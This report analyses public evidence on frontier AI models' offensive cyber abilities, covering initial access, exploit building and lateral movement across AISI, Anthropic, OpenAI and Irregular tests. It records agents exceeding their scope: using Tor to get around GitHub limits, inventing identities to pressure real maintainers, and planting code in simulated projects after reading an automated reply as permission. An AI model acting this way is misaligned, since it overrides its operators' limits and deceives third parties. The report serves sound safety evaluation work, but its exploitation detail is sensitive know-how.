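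AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Its security team discovered the activity on July 28, three days after it began, by noticing data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had been using Tor to get around some restrictions set by GitHub, the site that hosts the project. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. OpenAI says the task prompt listed the networks they could attack and named several systems as out of scope. But the prompt didn't explain what they could use the internet for, and AISI had provided internet access mainly so they could download tools. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe the challenge couldn't be solved within its intended scope. That error can't be the full explanation, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything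 they needed.

In a technical report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, AISI says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real people. An agent that thinks it is in a game may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

The incident's great strength as evidence about initial access is that it involved real people. It shows that an agent can choose a supply-chain route, research the people who control it, invent identities and keep up the pressure without step-by-step human direction. Few tests require even half of these steps.

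It's much weaker evidence that the approach works, because the most serious attempts failed against people exercising ordinary caution. AISI warns that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance rather than any technical barrier. An attacker could also try many projects and would need only one careless maintainer. But open-source projects let strangers propose changes, which a company guarding its secrets usually doesn't. The agent never reached the staff or internal defences of such a company.

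Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, but these counts don't give a reliable rate. Most of the 19 out-of-bounds actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and the runs weren't independent because later agents reused what earlier ones had left. AISI also stopped the activity after three days, so nobody knows whether a fresh identity and a few more weeks would have worked.

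### Simulated supply-chain attacks

AISI then built a test to study this behaviour safely. The model receives a difficult cybersecurity challenge that earlier attempts failed to solve, and internet access appears to have been left on by mistake. There is no real internet connection. Other language models generate the results of everything the model does, including what it sees on the simulated internet.

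GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, never completed a supply-chain attack in this test. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had again switched off the cyber classifiers. Astra created fake identities to deceive the simulated developers and delivered malicious code to their projects. It also used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. According to OpenAI's system card, in some runs it first made legitimate contributions to build trust.

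Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

Clearer instructions made the behaviour much rarer. OpenAI reports that it occurred in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether internet use was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% rate is less than half of the 29.2% that AISI published a few weeks later, and neither the system card nor Help Net Security's article explains the difference. OpenAI's lower rate is hard to attribute to a stricter definition of the behaviour, because AISI's figure counts only completed attacks. The ranking of the three models is therefore more informative than any single percentage.

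AISI designed this as a test of alignment, meaning whether a model stays within what its users want. The percentages show how often a model chose to attack and completed the attack in a simulated world. They are poor estimates of how often real developers would fall for the attack, because language models generated the developers' responses. Astra also frequently noted in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it. This suspicion might have made it more willing to attack.

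A model's own inclination to attack a supplier matters less when a state is using the model, because an intelligence service would instruct it to attack and might run one with no safeguards. The service would care much more about whether real maintainers accept the code, which the simulation can't show.

### Ways in that don't depend on software

A state can also get its first foothold by recruiting an employee, tampering with equipment being shipped to the target, sending someone into the building, or using access it bought or kept from an earlier operation. None of the public AI tests described so far includes any of these routes.

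Tests on simulated employees don't cover the recruited insider, because recruiting someone is different from tricking them. An employee tricked into clicking a bad link may report it an hour later, while a recruited one knows what is happening, can explain how the network is organised and may help for years. AI could perhaps help an intelligence service pick out promising candidates or draft the first approach. Testing this properly would mean trying to corrupt real people, which no responsible evaluator would do.

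Irregular left physical methods, such as getting close enough to a target to tap its Wi-Fi, out of SOLVE+ because AI systems can't currently carry them out. It accepts that these methods can be critical to an operation's success. The same limitation applies to intercepting hardware. A model might help write the code for a tampered device, but someone still has to get hold of the device and put it back in the delivery chain without anyone noticing.

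An attacker who has bought or inherited access can skip the initial access stage. RAND's top level of attacker, OC5, starts with access developed over decades. For such an attacker, the lack of evidence about AI and initial access may hardly matter, and tests that start inside the network become more relevant. The same is true of an intelligence service with a cooperative administrator. For a criminal group with no contacts and no existing footholds, getting in could remain the hardest part of an AI-assisted attack on a well-defended company.

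The starting point of a test may be a poor match for the access a state has. An inherited foothold might be a forgotten account at a subsidiary, several networks away from anything valuable, and it could stop working at the next password reset. A recruited administrator might start right next to the data. A range with one fixed starting machine represents neither situation well.

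## What do public results show about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities?

A vulnerability is a mistake in software or its settings that lets someone do something the owner didn't permit. An exploit is the code or input that takes advantage of it. AI systems now find hundreds of vulnerabilities in widely used products and turn many of them into working exploits. The evidence for this is better than for any other stage of a campaign, but a "successful exploit" can mean anything from control of one confined program to control of a whole machine.

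### From a suspected flaw to a dependable exploit

An attacker has to get through five steps, and a flaw can turn out to be useless at any of them.

| Step | What the attacker achieves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Spots a mistake in the code | The faulty code may never receive input that an outsider controls |
| Trigger | Finds an input that reaches the flaw and makes the program misbehave | The program may simply crash |
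| Control | Turns the misbehaviour into the power to run commands inside the program | A sandbox may confine the program, so the commands reach nothing of value |
| Defeat of further protections | Breaks out of the sandbox or gains an administrator's rights | The exploit may work only on the test machine |
| Reliability on the target | Makes the exploit work on the target's own version and settings, ideally first time | The target may install a fix first |

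In April 2026, Anthropic described its first tests of Claude Mythos Preview in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The model found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that crashes the program but would be hard to exploit. It also found a flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers apart on shared hardware. The flaw let one customer's machine corrupt memory outside its own boundaries, but the model couldn't build a working exploit from it.

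The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was even harder to attack remotely. Mythos Preview found many flaws there that another machine could trigger, but Linux's layers of defence kept it from exploiting any of them, even after several thousand scans. It succeeded only in local attacks, which start from an ordinary user's account on the machine and end with full control.

On FreeBSD, another operating system, the model got much further. It found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that lets anyone on the internet take full control of a server running a common file-sharing service. Anthropic says it tested its exploits with all defences enabled, but the defences that would normally stop this kind of attack did not cover that part of FreeBSD's code.

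In Anthropic's internal benchmark, fewer than 2% of the crashes Mythos Preview produced gave it complete control of the program. Anthropic ran the model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash from each on a five-level scale. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at the two lowest levels, a handful at the next two, and complete control, the top level, on ten targets. More attempts per target would probably have raised the share that reached the top level. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, never got past the third level.

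### FrontierCyber

Anthropic's searches, like others in real software, give no success rate. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark that tries to solve this problem by specifying the goal instead of the flaw. The model gets a real product, such as a phone, router, database or program that opens image files, and an objective, such as reading a protected file. Irregular plants no vulnerability and doesn't tell the model where to look. The model proves success by recovering a hidden value, as in a CTF task.

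Most of the products keep their normal defences. Every model starts from the same position with the same tools, so the results are comparable. But the total score combines discovering new flaws with building exploits for known ones, because some challenges use old versions of products whose flaws are already public.

Nobody knows the solutions in advance, so Irregular predicts how hard each challenge is from factors such as how closely people have already examined the code, how many flaws an attack would probably need to combine, and how strong the defences are. The products also change as their makers fix flaws, so Irregular compares models only on the same dated snapshot of the benchmark.

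Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | None | None |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as Sol, a large improvement between two models from the same company. People's difficulty ratings seem to be a poor guide to how difficult challenges are for these models, at least below the Elite level. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol did slightly worse on Easy challenges than on either.

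Astra solved none of the Elite challenges, but this is also limited evidence because, as OpenAI notes, there were only seven. If Astra had a one-in-four chance of solving each, it would still fail all seven about 13% of the time. The result makes a high success rate on such targets unlikely, but it doesn't rule out an occasional success, which may be enough for a state.

Astra's findings show how much zero-days can vary in value. In a widely used database system, Astra found a flaw that lets anyone with network access to the server run commands on it with the database's rights, which could be very useful to a spy. On a modern phone, it found that an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them. This breaks the phone's rules, but the attacker could already read the messages.

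The third finding was a new flaw in the part of a common browser that runs websites' code. Astra found the flaw and used it to run its own commands inside the browser. However, Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which normally confines whatever a web page does. Irregular says that, under ordinary settings, an attacker would need another exploit to escape the sandbox. Astra's exploit alone would therefore not have compromised the computer of someone who visited a malicious page.

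Irregular did this work with OpenAI and thanks the company for its commitment to testing, but doesn't say who paid for the work. A developer's involvement gives a tester some reason to be tactful. Irregular still reported that Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened targets, a less dramatic conclusion than OpenAI's.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a complete browser attack, in which opening a file was enough to let Astra escape the sandbox and run commands on the computer. OpenAI cites this attack as one reason for rating Astra's cyber capability as Critical. The model's system card says Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version of the browser that turned out to lack some normal protections, and needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account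 within 12 hours.

OpenAI's staff supervised these runs but weren't allowed to suggest ideas. Astra had the products' source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular ran its tests without public internet access. The extra resources may explain why OpenAI got further, but so might easier targets, which readers can't rule out because OpenAI hasn't named the products. OpenAI also hasn't reported a success rate, only successes. The two results are compatible if Astra can defeat some hardened products with enough effort but can't do so reliably.

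### Mythos Preview and its successors

Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in building exploits. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs web page code, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Both models attacked the JavaScript engine alone, without the browser's sandbox.

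Anthropic also reports exploits for every major browser. In the most serious case, a web page could give an attacker control of the core of the visitor's operating system. The model found the initial weaknesses on its own, but Anthropic's researchers then worked with it to extend the attack. This is good evidence of what a skilled team could do with the model, but weaker evidence of what the model could do alone.

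Two academic benchmarks measured exploit-building more systematically. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, gives a model 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine used by Chrome. It checks for 16 separate achievements, from reaching the flaw to running any code the attacker chooses. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview could run any code it chose on 21 of the flaws. No other model did so with the same software, though one did on two flaws with a proprietary scaffold.

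One of those Mythos Preview exploits worked almost every time, while publicly known exploits for the same flaw worked only some of the time. Cheng and colleagues point out that a real attacker may get just one attempt. Seunghyun Lee, who helped create the benchmark, said he had once discussed the approach it used with another expert and dismissed it as too complex.

ExploitGym, the other benchmark, covers 898 known flaws in a wider range of software. Its basic version turns off several standard protections and allows two hours per flaw. Mythos Preview ran unauthorised code on 157 targets using the intended flaw, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Including successes through other flaws raises the totals to 226 and 36. The stricter count is right for measuring the ability to exploit a given flaw, but an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked.

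Both benchmarks use known flaws, so models can score higher by relying on memory. Astra later scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI warns that this score may be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then exploited a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI therefore built a set of 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends. Astra scored 39% on this set, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The drop may exaggerate the effect of memory, because ExploitBench counts the best of five attempts and gives credit for partial progress, while OpenAI describes the newer results by how often Astra achieved full code execution.

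Newer models have gone further. *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model built five working exploit chains in lab tests, covering Chrome, Safari, Windows and Linux. The software makers have since fixed the flaws Anthropic reported.

The largest published run is OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel in October 2026, using a model called GPT-6 Cyber. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes how AI agents first narrowed the search to the 7% of the code that an ordinary user could reach and that mattered for security. The run then went through most of the steps from suspicion to exploit:

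- Within 12 hours, agents reported 2,308 possible flaws.
- Other agents managed to trigger 1,724 of them.
- Agents built 1,169 exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of a machine with standard protections switched on.
- These exploits came from 948 distinct flaws.

The run cost about $1.2 million in computing credits, or $1,279 per flaw exploited. That excludes the cost of staff, who reviewed every exploit before anything went to the kernel's maintainers. In an earlier run, agents reported 200 successes, but human reviewers found that 20 had used a different flaw from the one assigned.

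All 948 flaws require the attacker to already have an account on the machine, so they would help an intruder gain privileges but not get in. The machines ran a stock desktop system, and an organisation that removes unneeded features from its servers might be exposed to fewer of these flaws.

### Independent checks

Most of the strongest results come from the companies that built the models. These companies have the best access to the models, but they also gain from showing that the models are powerful. Outside evidence confirms the improvement in exploitation more clearly than in discovery.

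AISI found that Mythos Preview solved expert-level CTF tasks 73% of the time. No model could complete any of those tasks before April 2025. This supports Anthropic's general claim, but solving a puzzle that was designed to have a solution is very different from exploiting a hardened browser.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-building. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and found Mythos 5 only modestly better. Epoch's analysis was independent, but many of the scores it used came from AI developers.

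Vulnerability discovery was harder to judge. The number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Mythos Preview's release. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model to secure software. Epoch thinks the increase could partly reflect this spending, because earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget.

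Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, support that explanation. Its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Curl is a single, unusually well-examined program, but the result suggests that repeated searches can leave much less for the next model to find.

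The security researcher Sean Heelan independently tested what it costs to produce exploits with older models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.2 shows how AI can generate real-world cyber exploits* reports that systems built on GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 produced more than 40 working exploits for one new flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. A typical attempt cost about $30. The hardest exploit, which got past several modern protections, took just over three hours and cost about $50. QuickJS is a much easier target than a major browser, so these prices don't carry over directly to browsers.

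The table shows who ran each main test and how far the result went.

| Result | Who ran it | Furthest step reached |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber browser case | Irregular, working with OpenAI | Control inside the browser, with the sandbox off |
| ExploitBench | Anthropic for Claude, with results verified by the benchmark's creators; OpenAI for Astra | Control of the JavaScript engine, but not of a complete browser |
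| ExploitGym, Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Unauthorised code execution, with several protections off |
| FreeBSD exploit | Anthropic | Full control of a server in a lab |
| Astra's browser chain | OpenAI | Control of a computer running the official release |
| Linux search | OpenAI | Full control of a standard machine, starting from an ordinary account |
| QuickJS exploits | Sean Heelan | Exploits past several protections, in a small program |

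None of these results measures how reliably an exploit works on a particular organisation's machines. Tests on the official release of a browser come close, since many organisations use that release. But a real target may add monitoring, restrict what the browser can do or run a slightly different version, and the attacker usually can't practise on the target's machines.

### Why this stage has the best evidence

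Computers can check most of the results. A crash is easy to detect, and a model can recover a hidden value only if its exploit works. Carlini and colleagues say the tool they used to confirm memory errors had produced no false positives in FFmpeg. Logic flaws, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person, are harder to check because the program appears to work normally.

The work can also be done on one computer. A tester can copy the program, have hundreds of agents attack it at the same time, and restore it after every failure. The test needs no real employees or defenders and harms nobody outside the lab.

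Companies also have a strong reason to pay for these searches, because they can fix the flaws found in testing. Once the maker has fixed a flaw, researchers can publish what they found, and other people can check it. Anthropic published digital fingerprints of its unreleased reports so that it can later prove what it had found at the time. Publishing a better way to hide inside a company's network for a year has no similar public benefit.

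Slow repairs still limit what outsiders can verify. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's results, software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found. Professional reviewers had manually checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic extrapolated its estimate of thousands of serious flaws from that sample.

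### How much do exploits limit a state?

In January 2016 Rob Joyce, then head of the hacking unit of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, told the USENIX Enigma security conference that people overestimate how much states depend on zero-days. He argued that patience and focus will usually get an attacker into a large corporate network without zero-days, because other routes, such as stolen passwords and known flaws that the owner hasn't fixed, are easier, less risky and often more productive.

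Joyce knew the subject unusually well, but he had a reason to play down zero-days, because critics were attacking the NSA for keeping them secret. If he was right, an AI system that produces zero-days removes a constraint that states rarely face.

Figures on how intrusions begin partly support his argument. In the 2024 cases where the security company Mandiant could identify the way in, exploits were the most common at 33%, ahead of stolen credentials at 16% and phishing at 14%. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches put exploits at 20%, slightly behind stolen credentials at 22%. However, these figures include known flaws as well as zero-days, cover all kinds of attackers, and count only the intrusions that somebody noticed.

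More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) quotes Google as saying that the mechanics of intrusions haven't changed, and that attackers still rely on stolen credentials and unpatched systems. But Google also counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, up from an average of 8 a month in 2025. August could be unusual, and the count includes exploits by criminals as well as states.

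Joyce's argument is weakest for well-defended targets. He was talking about large corporate networks in general, many of which leave easier routes open. If an organisation fixes known flaws quickly, requires a second proof of identity and watches its accounts closely, stolen passwords and old flaws become much less useful. The attacker then needs a new flaw, an insider or access through a trusted supplier. Cheap exploits therefore matter most against organisations with these defences.

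When exploits are cheap, losing one also matters less. An agency has reason to protect an expensive zero-day, because defenders who discover it can get it fixed everywhere. With hundreds in reserve, it can risk losing a few and use them on targets that previously wouldn't have been worth an expensive exploit. OpenAI's figure of $1,279 shows how low the price can go for local flaws in Linux, but it's an average over a huge search. An agency that needs a way into one particular product from the internet may have to pay far more or find nothing.

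Even an organisation that installs every fix is vulnerable between a fix's release and its installation. Google found an attacker's system that compared software before and after a fix, identified the flaw, then wrote an exploit and launched it without human involvement. Many such attempts fail, but an attacker needs only one working exploit. After fixes for two flaws in the web programming language PHP were released in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online that didn't work.

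Defenders can use the same models, and they can often search open-source software before attackers do. By the end of OpenAI's ten-day Linux project, maintainers had put fixes for 61 of the flaws into the main version of the kernel. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote in November that fixes seemed to be arriving faster than new reports, which he said would be lovely "if true", according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities*. But users aren't protected until the fixes in the main version reach their machines.

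Carlini and colleagues distinguish between defences that make an attack tedious and defences that create a hard barrier. AI weakens the first kind because a model can repeat tedious work thousands of times. Hard barriers should hold up better, so two organisations with the same number of security controls may now have very different levels of protection.

The benefit also depends on which state is attacking. Attackers at RAND's top level already have expertise years ahead of public research, so AI might mainly give them more exploits at a lower price. A state with few skilled researchers could gain a new ability. Anthropic reports that its engineers with no security training got working exploits overnight by asking Mythos Preview for them.

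## What do public results show about moving through a network?

An exploit usually gives an intruder access to one machine or account, but the data they want is usually elsewhere. To reach it, they have to move through the network and gain more access rights, a stage called lateral movement. AI systems have quickly become much better at this. In April 2026, the best model AISI had tested could take over a small, weakly defended network in three out of ten attempts. By December, two newer models were taking over a better-protected network in every completed run. But nobody was watching either network for intruders, and both networks were smaller and more orderly than a large company's.

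### What lateral movement demands

Many large organisations manage their Windows computers with Active Directory, a Microsoft system that records every account and machine and decides who can log in where. The servers that run it, called domain controllers, store a credential for every account in their part of the network, so whoever controls one controls nearly everything in that part. An organisation can divide its network into forests, which are separate Active Directory systems with their own administrators. Breaking into one forest shouldn't automatically give an intruder rights in another.

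Suppose an intruder has taken over a salesperson's laptop and wants the company's research files, which the salesperson's account can't open. A technician who supports both sales and research might have an account that can, but the intruder doesn't yet know who the technicians are, which machines they use or what their accounts can access. Each new account or machine reveals a little more. The intruder has to track which credentials work on which machines and choose where to go next, often with little evidence about which choice will help.

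Many choices lead nowhere. A password may have expired, or a promising server may turn out to hold old invoices. Ambiguous failures are harder, because the intruder can't tell whether the idea was wrong or just a detail of how they tried it. They lose a good route if they give up too early, but persisting too long wastes days and, on a monitored network, leaves more evidence for defenders. An AI agent has to make these judgements over many hours without losing track of what it has already tried.

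A planted path makes all this easier, because every obstacle on it has a solution and persistence is more likely to pay off.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI planted attack paths in its earlier ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

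Most of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 came from the three runs that completed all 32 steps. Its ten runs averaged 22 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 did. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one complete run, but at a monitored company any incomplete run could reveal the attacker.

Cooling Tower is a range focused on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. Mythos Preview didn't finish it in April. AISI warned that this doesn't necessarily show a weakness with industrial systems, because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the range. In any long test, a failure at one step hides what the model could have done at later ones.

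In May, AISI published results for a newer checkpoint (a later version) of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, making it the first model to complete Cooling Tower. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, two equally capable models could easily differ by three successes through luck, so Mythos Preview's rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones is weak evidence on its own. Together with the first completions of Cooling Tower, it makes a real improvement likely. AISI concluded that a model's abilities can jump without a new release, so a published score may be out of date even if the model's name hasn't changed.

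### Zero Energy

The AI Security Institute (AISI) built its next range, Zero Energy, with "no intentionally planted route to compromise", according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The range simulates the network of a fictional company that produces sensitive commercial research, a plausible target for espionage. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on cyber defence, helped review its security.

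The network has three separate Active Directory forests, one each for corporate systems, management and research. Help Net Security lists its main protections:

- single sign-on, which gives staff one managed login for many services
- a dedicated workstation for administrators' most powerful accounts
- signed or encrypted internal traffic
- endpoint protection, which is software that looks for malicious activity on individual machines

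These controls obstruct lateral movement. The dedicated workstation, for example, helps keep powerful credentials off the ordinary machines an intruder is likely to reach first. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, citing another outlet's summary, that the NCSC's review found no complete route to the objective.

To succeed, a model had to recover the stored form of the password for the research domain's built-in administrator account. An attacker who has it can take administrative control of the domain's Windows systems. AISI gave the models this objective without hints and separately monitored their actions to keep them within the test.

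| Model | Successful runs | Median time per success | Median cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successes | No successes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an infrastructure problem. Many headlines used GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run took nearly three times as long.

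Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable on this network. A model with a 75% chance of success on each run would succeed in all twelve only about 3% of the time. But AISI repeated the test on one network, so the results don't show what share of similarly protected networks the model could defeat. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes AISI thanking the company for designing and building AISI's earlier ranges too. Tests on networks from other designers would help show whether the models' success depends on SpecterOps' design habits.

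The low cost matters more for criminals than for states. RAND's second-lowest level of attacker, a lone professional, has up to $10,000 for an operation, enough for almost 60 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. That median covers only the use of the model, not the cost of getting into the network, and assumes that the attacker can use the model without its safeguards.

If every model fails on a range with no known route, nobody can tell whether the models are too weak or the network can't be beaten from that starting position. The Astra models succeeded, so at least one route existed, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failure reflects a limit on what Sol could do under the test's conditions.

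The models also worked in a way AISI hadn't seen before in its ranges. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, as Help Net Security reports from AISI's technical paper. They drew on cryptography and operating system internals. AISI takes this as a sign of stronger autonomous problem-solving. The range itself may partly explain the new behavior, because models have less reason to do original research when a range has a planted path. But it can't be the whole explanation, since Sol faced the same range and failed.

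AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told *The Guardian*, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Progress had already exceeded forecasts that AISI kept raising throughout the year, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. AISI underestimated progress even though it builds these tests and has early access to new models, so other people's estimates of how long a defence will last may be unreliable too.

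The published results for the Astra models and Mythos Preview aren't directly comparable, because Mythos Preview was tested on an easier range. AISI's Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI models, and AISI plans to test other companies' models later. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* says the tests revealed the Astra models to be far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. They may well be better, but showing that would take results from the same range.

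### What each limit does to the result

The router error most limits what Zero Energy shows about lateral movement. AISI intended the models to break into the company's outward-facing machines before they could reach its internal systems. The error let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could contact protected services and domain controllers directly from their starting machine. They still had no login credentials. AISI calls this a position of "assumed compromise", but many intruders who have just gained a foothold couldn't contact a company's most important servers this directly.

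The models may therefore have skipped some of the movement the range was meant to test. Zero Energy is strong evidence that they can defeat hardened services they can already contact, but weaker evidence that they can get from one closed-off part of a network to another. The error was realistic, since real companies also misconfigure routers and AISI's own review missed it. An attacker can still use a route that depends on such a mistake, but the result is then weaker evidence of what the models can do in networks without the mistake.

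Zero Energy had no security team. Its endpoint protection ran automatically, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or tried to remove the intruder. A median GPT-6.2 Astra run lasts about 15.5 hours, which would give a team on duty around the clock many chances to intervene. Whatever its technical controls, the "hardened" network also fell short of RAND's second security level, SL2, which requires qualified security staff to be available at all times.

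AISI also turned off a group of Windows protections known as virtualization-based security, because they didn't work well on simulated machines. One of them, Credential Guard, keeps some login secrets in a separate part of the machine that even its administrator can't normally read. Turning it off may have made credentials easier to steal. If the models relied on secrets that Credential Guard would have protected, the result might not carry over to a network that uses it, but if they attacked other services, switching it on might have changed little.

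The machines' software updates dated from before September 2026. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, according to Diario TI, so the network was at least two months behind, and a model could have used flaws that vendors had already fixed. Many real companies are further behind than that, although the NCSC advises organisations to install fixes for internet-facing systems within hours. The result is weaker evidence about hardened targets that keep every machine up to date.

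The network was small, ran entirely on the company's own machines and had no real users. AISI says fully on-premises networks are unusual today because most organisations use cloud services to manage logins and security. The absence of users could make an attack harder or easier, since real staff help intruders by leaving passwords in documents and clicking on malicious links, but they also notice when something strange happens on their computers.

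The goal was also narrow. A run ended once the model recovered the administrator's credential, so the model didn't have to find particular research files, copy them or keep its access. This is still a fairly demanding goal for lateral movement alone, since few accounts have more power. But a spy who wants one scientist's files might need only that scientist's account, which could take fewer moves and attract less attention than taking over the whole domain.

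AISI switched off the models' usual safeguards, so the result is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do with the public versions. It is more relevant to a state, which might get hold of a model without safeguards or build its own. Help Net Security quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as saying that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, will probably gain comparable abilities during 2027. He bases this on AISI's reporting that such models trail the leading ones by four to six months.

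These limits weaken conclusions about real networks much more than the comparison between models. AISI reports the same conditions for all three models, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every time. The old updates and missing security team therefore weren't enough to make Zero Energy easy, and the Astra models improved substantially on Sol in some way.

The test conditions probably held the Astra models back. AISI says better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could all have improved the results. It didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, but a state-grade team would have experts to suggest ideas when a model got stuck.

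### What AISI and the NCSC conclude

AISI concludes that both Astra models can compromise a simulated, hardened network without human help or a known attack path. It thinks the models' abilities probably exceed what it has shown, and says there is currently no evidence that the acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow. Its results support the claim of rapid progress better than they support any particular forecast, since they come from three ranges and a handful of models over eight months.

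AISI declines to conclude that the models could avoid detection, keep their access or cause harm in a live network, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. It also says an attacker would still have to get in and then avoid or outpace any security team.

Haigh of the NCSC thinks it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could, on their own, compromise some British companies' networks, particularly those that don't meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed set of basic protections, or the Cyber Assessment Framework, a more detailed set of NCSC standards. The NCSC expects defenders could probably detect such attacks, but detection helps only if they respond in time.

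This claim depends not only on the test result but also on what the NCSC knows about the state of British networks, which it sees far more of than most observers do. Haigh notes that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If a model can defeat the better protected network, it should be able to defeat at least some worse ones. That argument is weaker because Zero Energy was also easier in some respects. It was smaller than a typical company network and gave the models an unusually good starting position.

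The NCSC's claim also reveals little about hardened targets, because organisations that don't meet Cyber Essentials lack even basic protections. Haigh says the results "should not be read as proof" that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation today, and that they provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. Both positions are reasonable and compatible, since a model may threaten thousands of ordinary companies before anyone knows whether it can defeat an organisation that prepares for foreign intelligence services.

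The NCSC still wants organisations to act before that question is answered. In its view, any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. Most of its advice, such as protecting administrators' accounts, monitoring continuously and taking systems offline if nobody can maintain them, is familiar, but Haigh says the urgency is new.

### How academic tests compare

Mamun and colleagues' assumed-breach experiment helps explain why it is so important to test models on a network without a planted path. The models that could carry out an expert's whole plan did less well when they had to make their own, so planning seems to have been harder for them than execution.

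The table arranges the tests by how much of the route the model had to work out for itself.

| Test | What the model received | Known route to the objective | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamun and colleagues, expert's plan | An assumed breach and nine planned steps | Yes | All nine steps, by three models |
| Mamun and colleagues, model's own plan | An assumed breach and a goal | Yes | 16 of the 20 tasks the model set itself |
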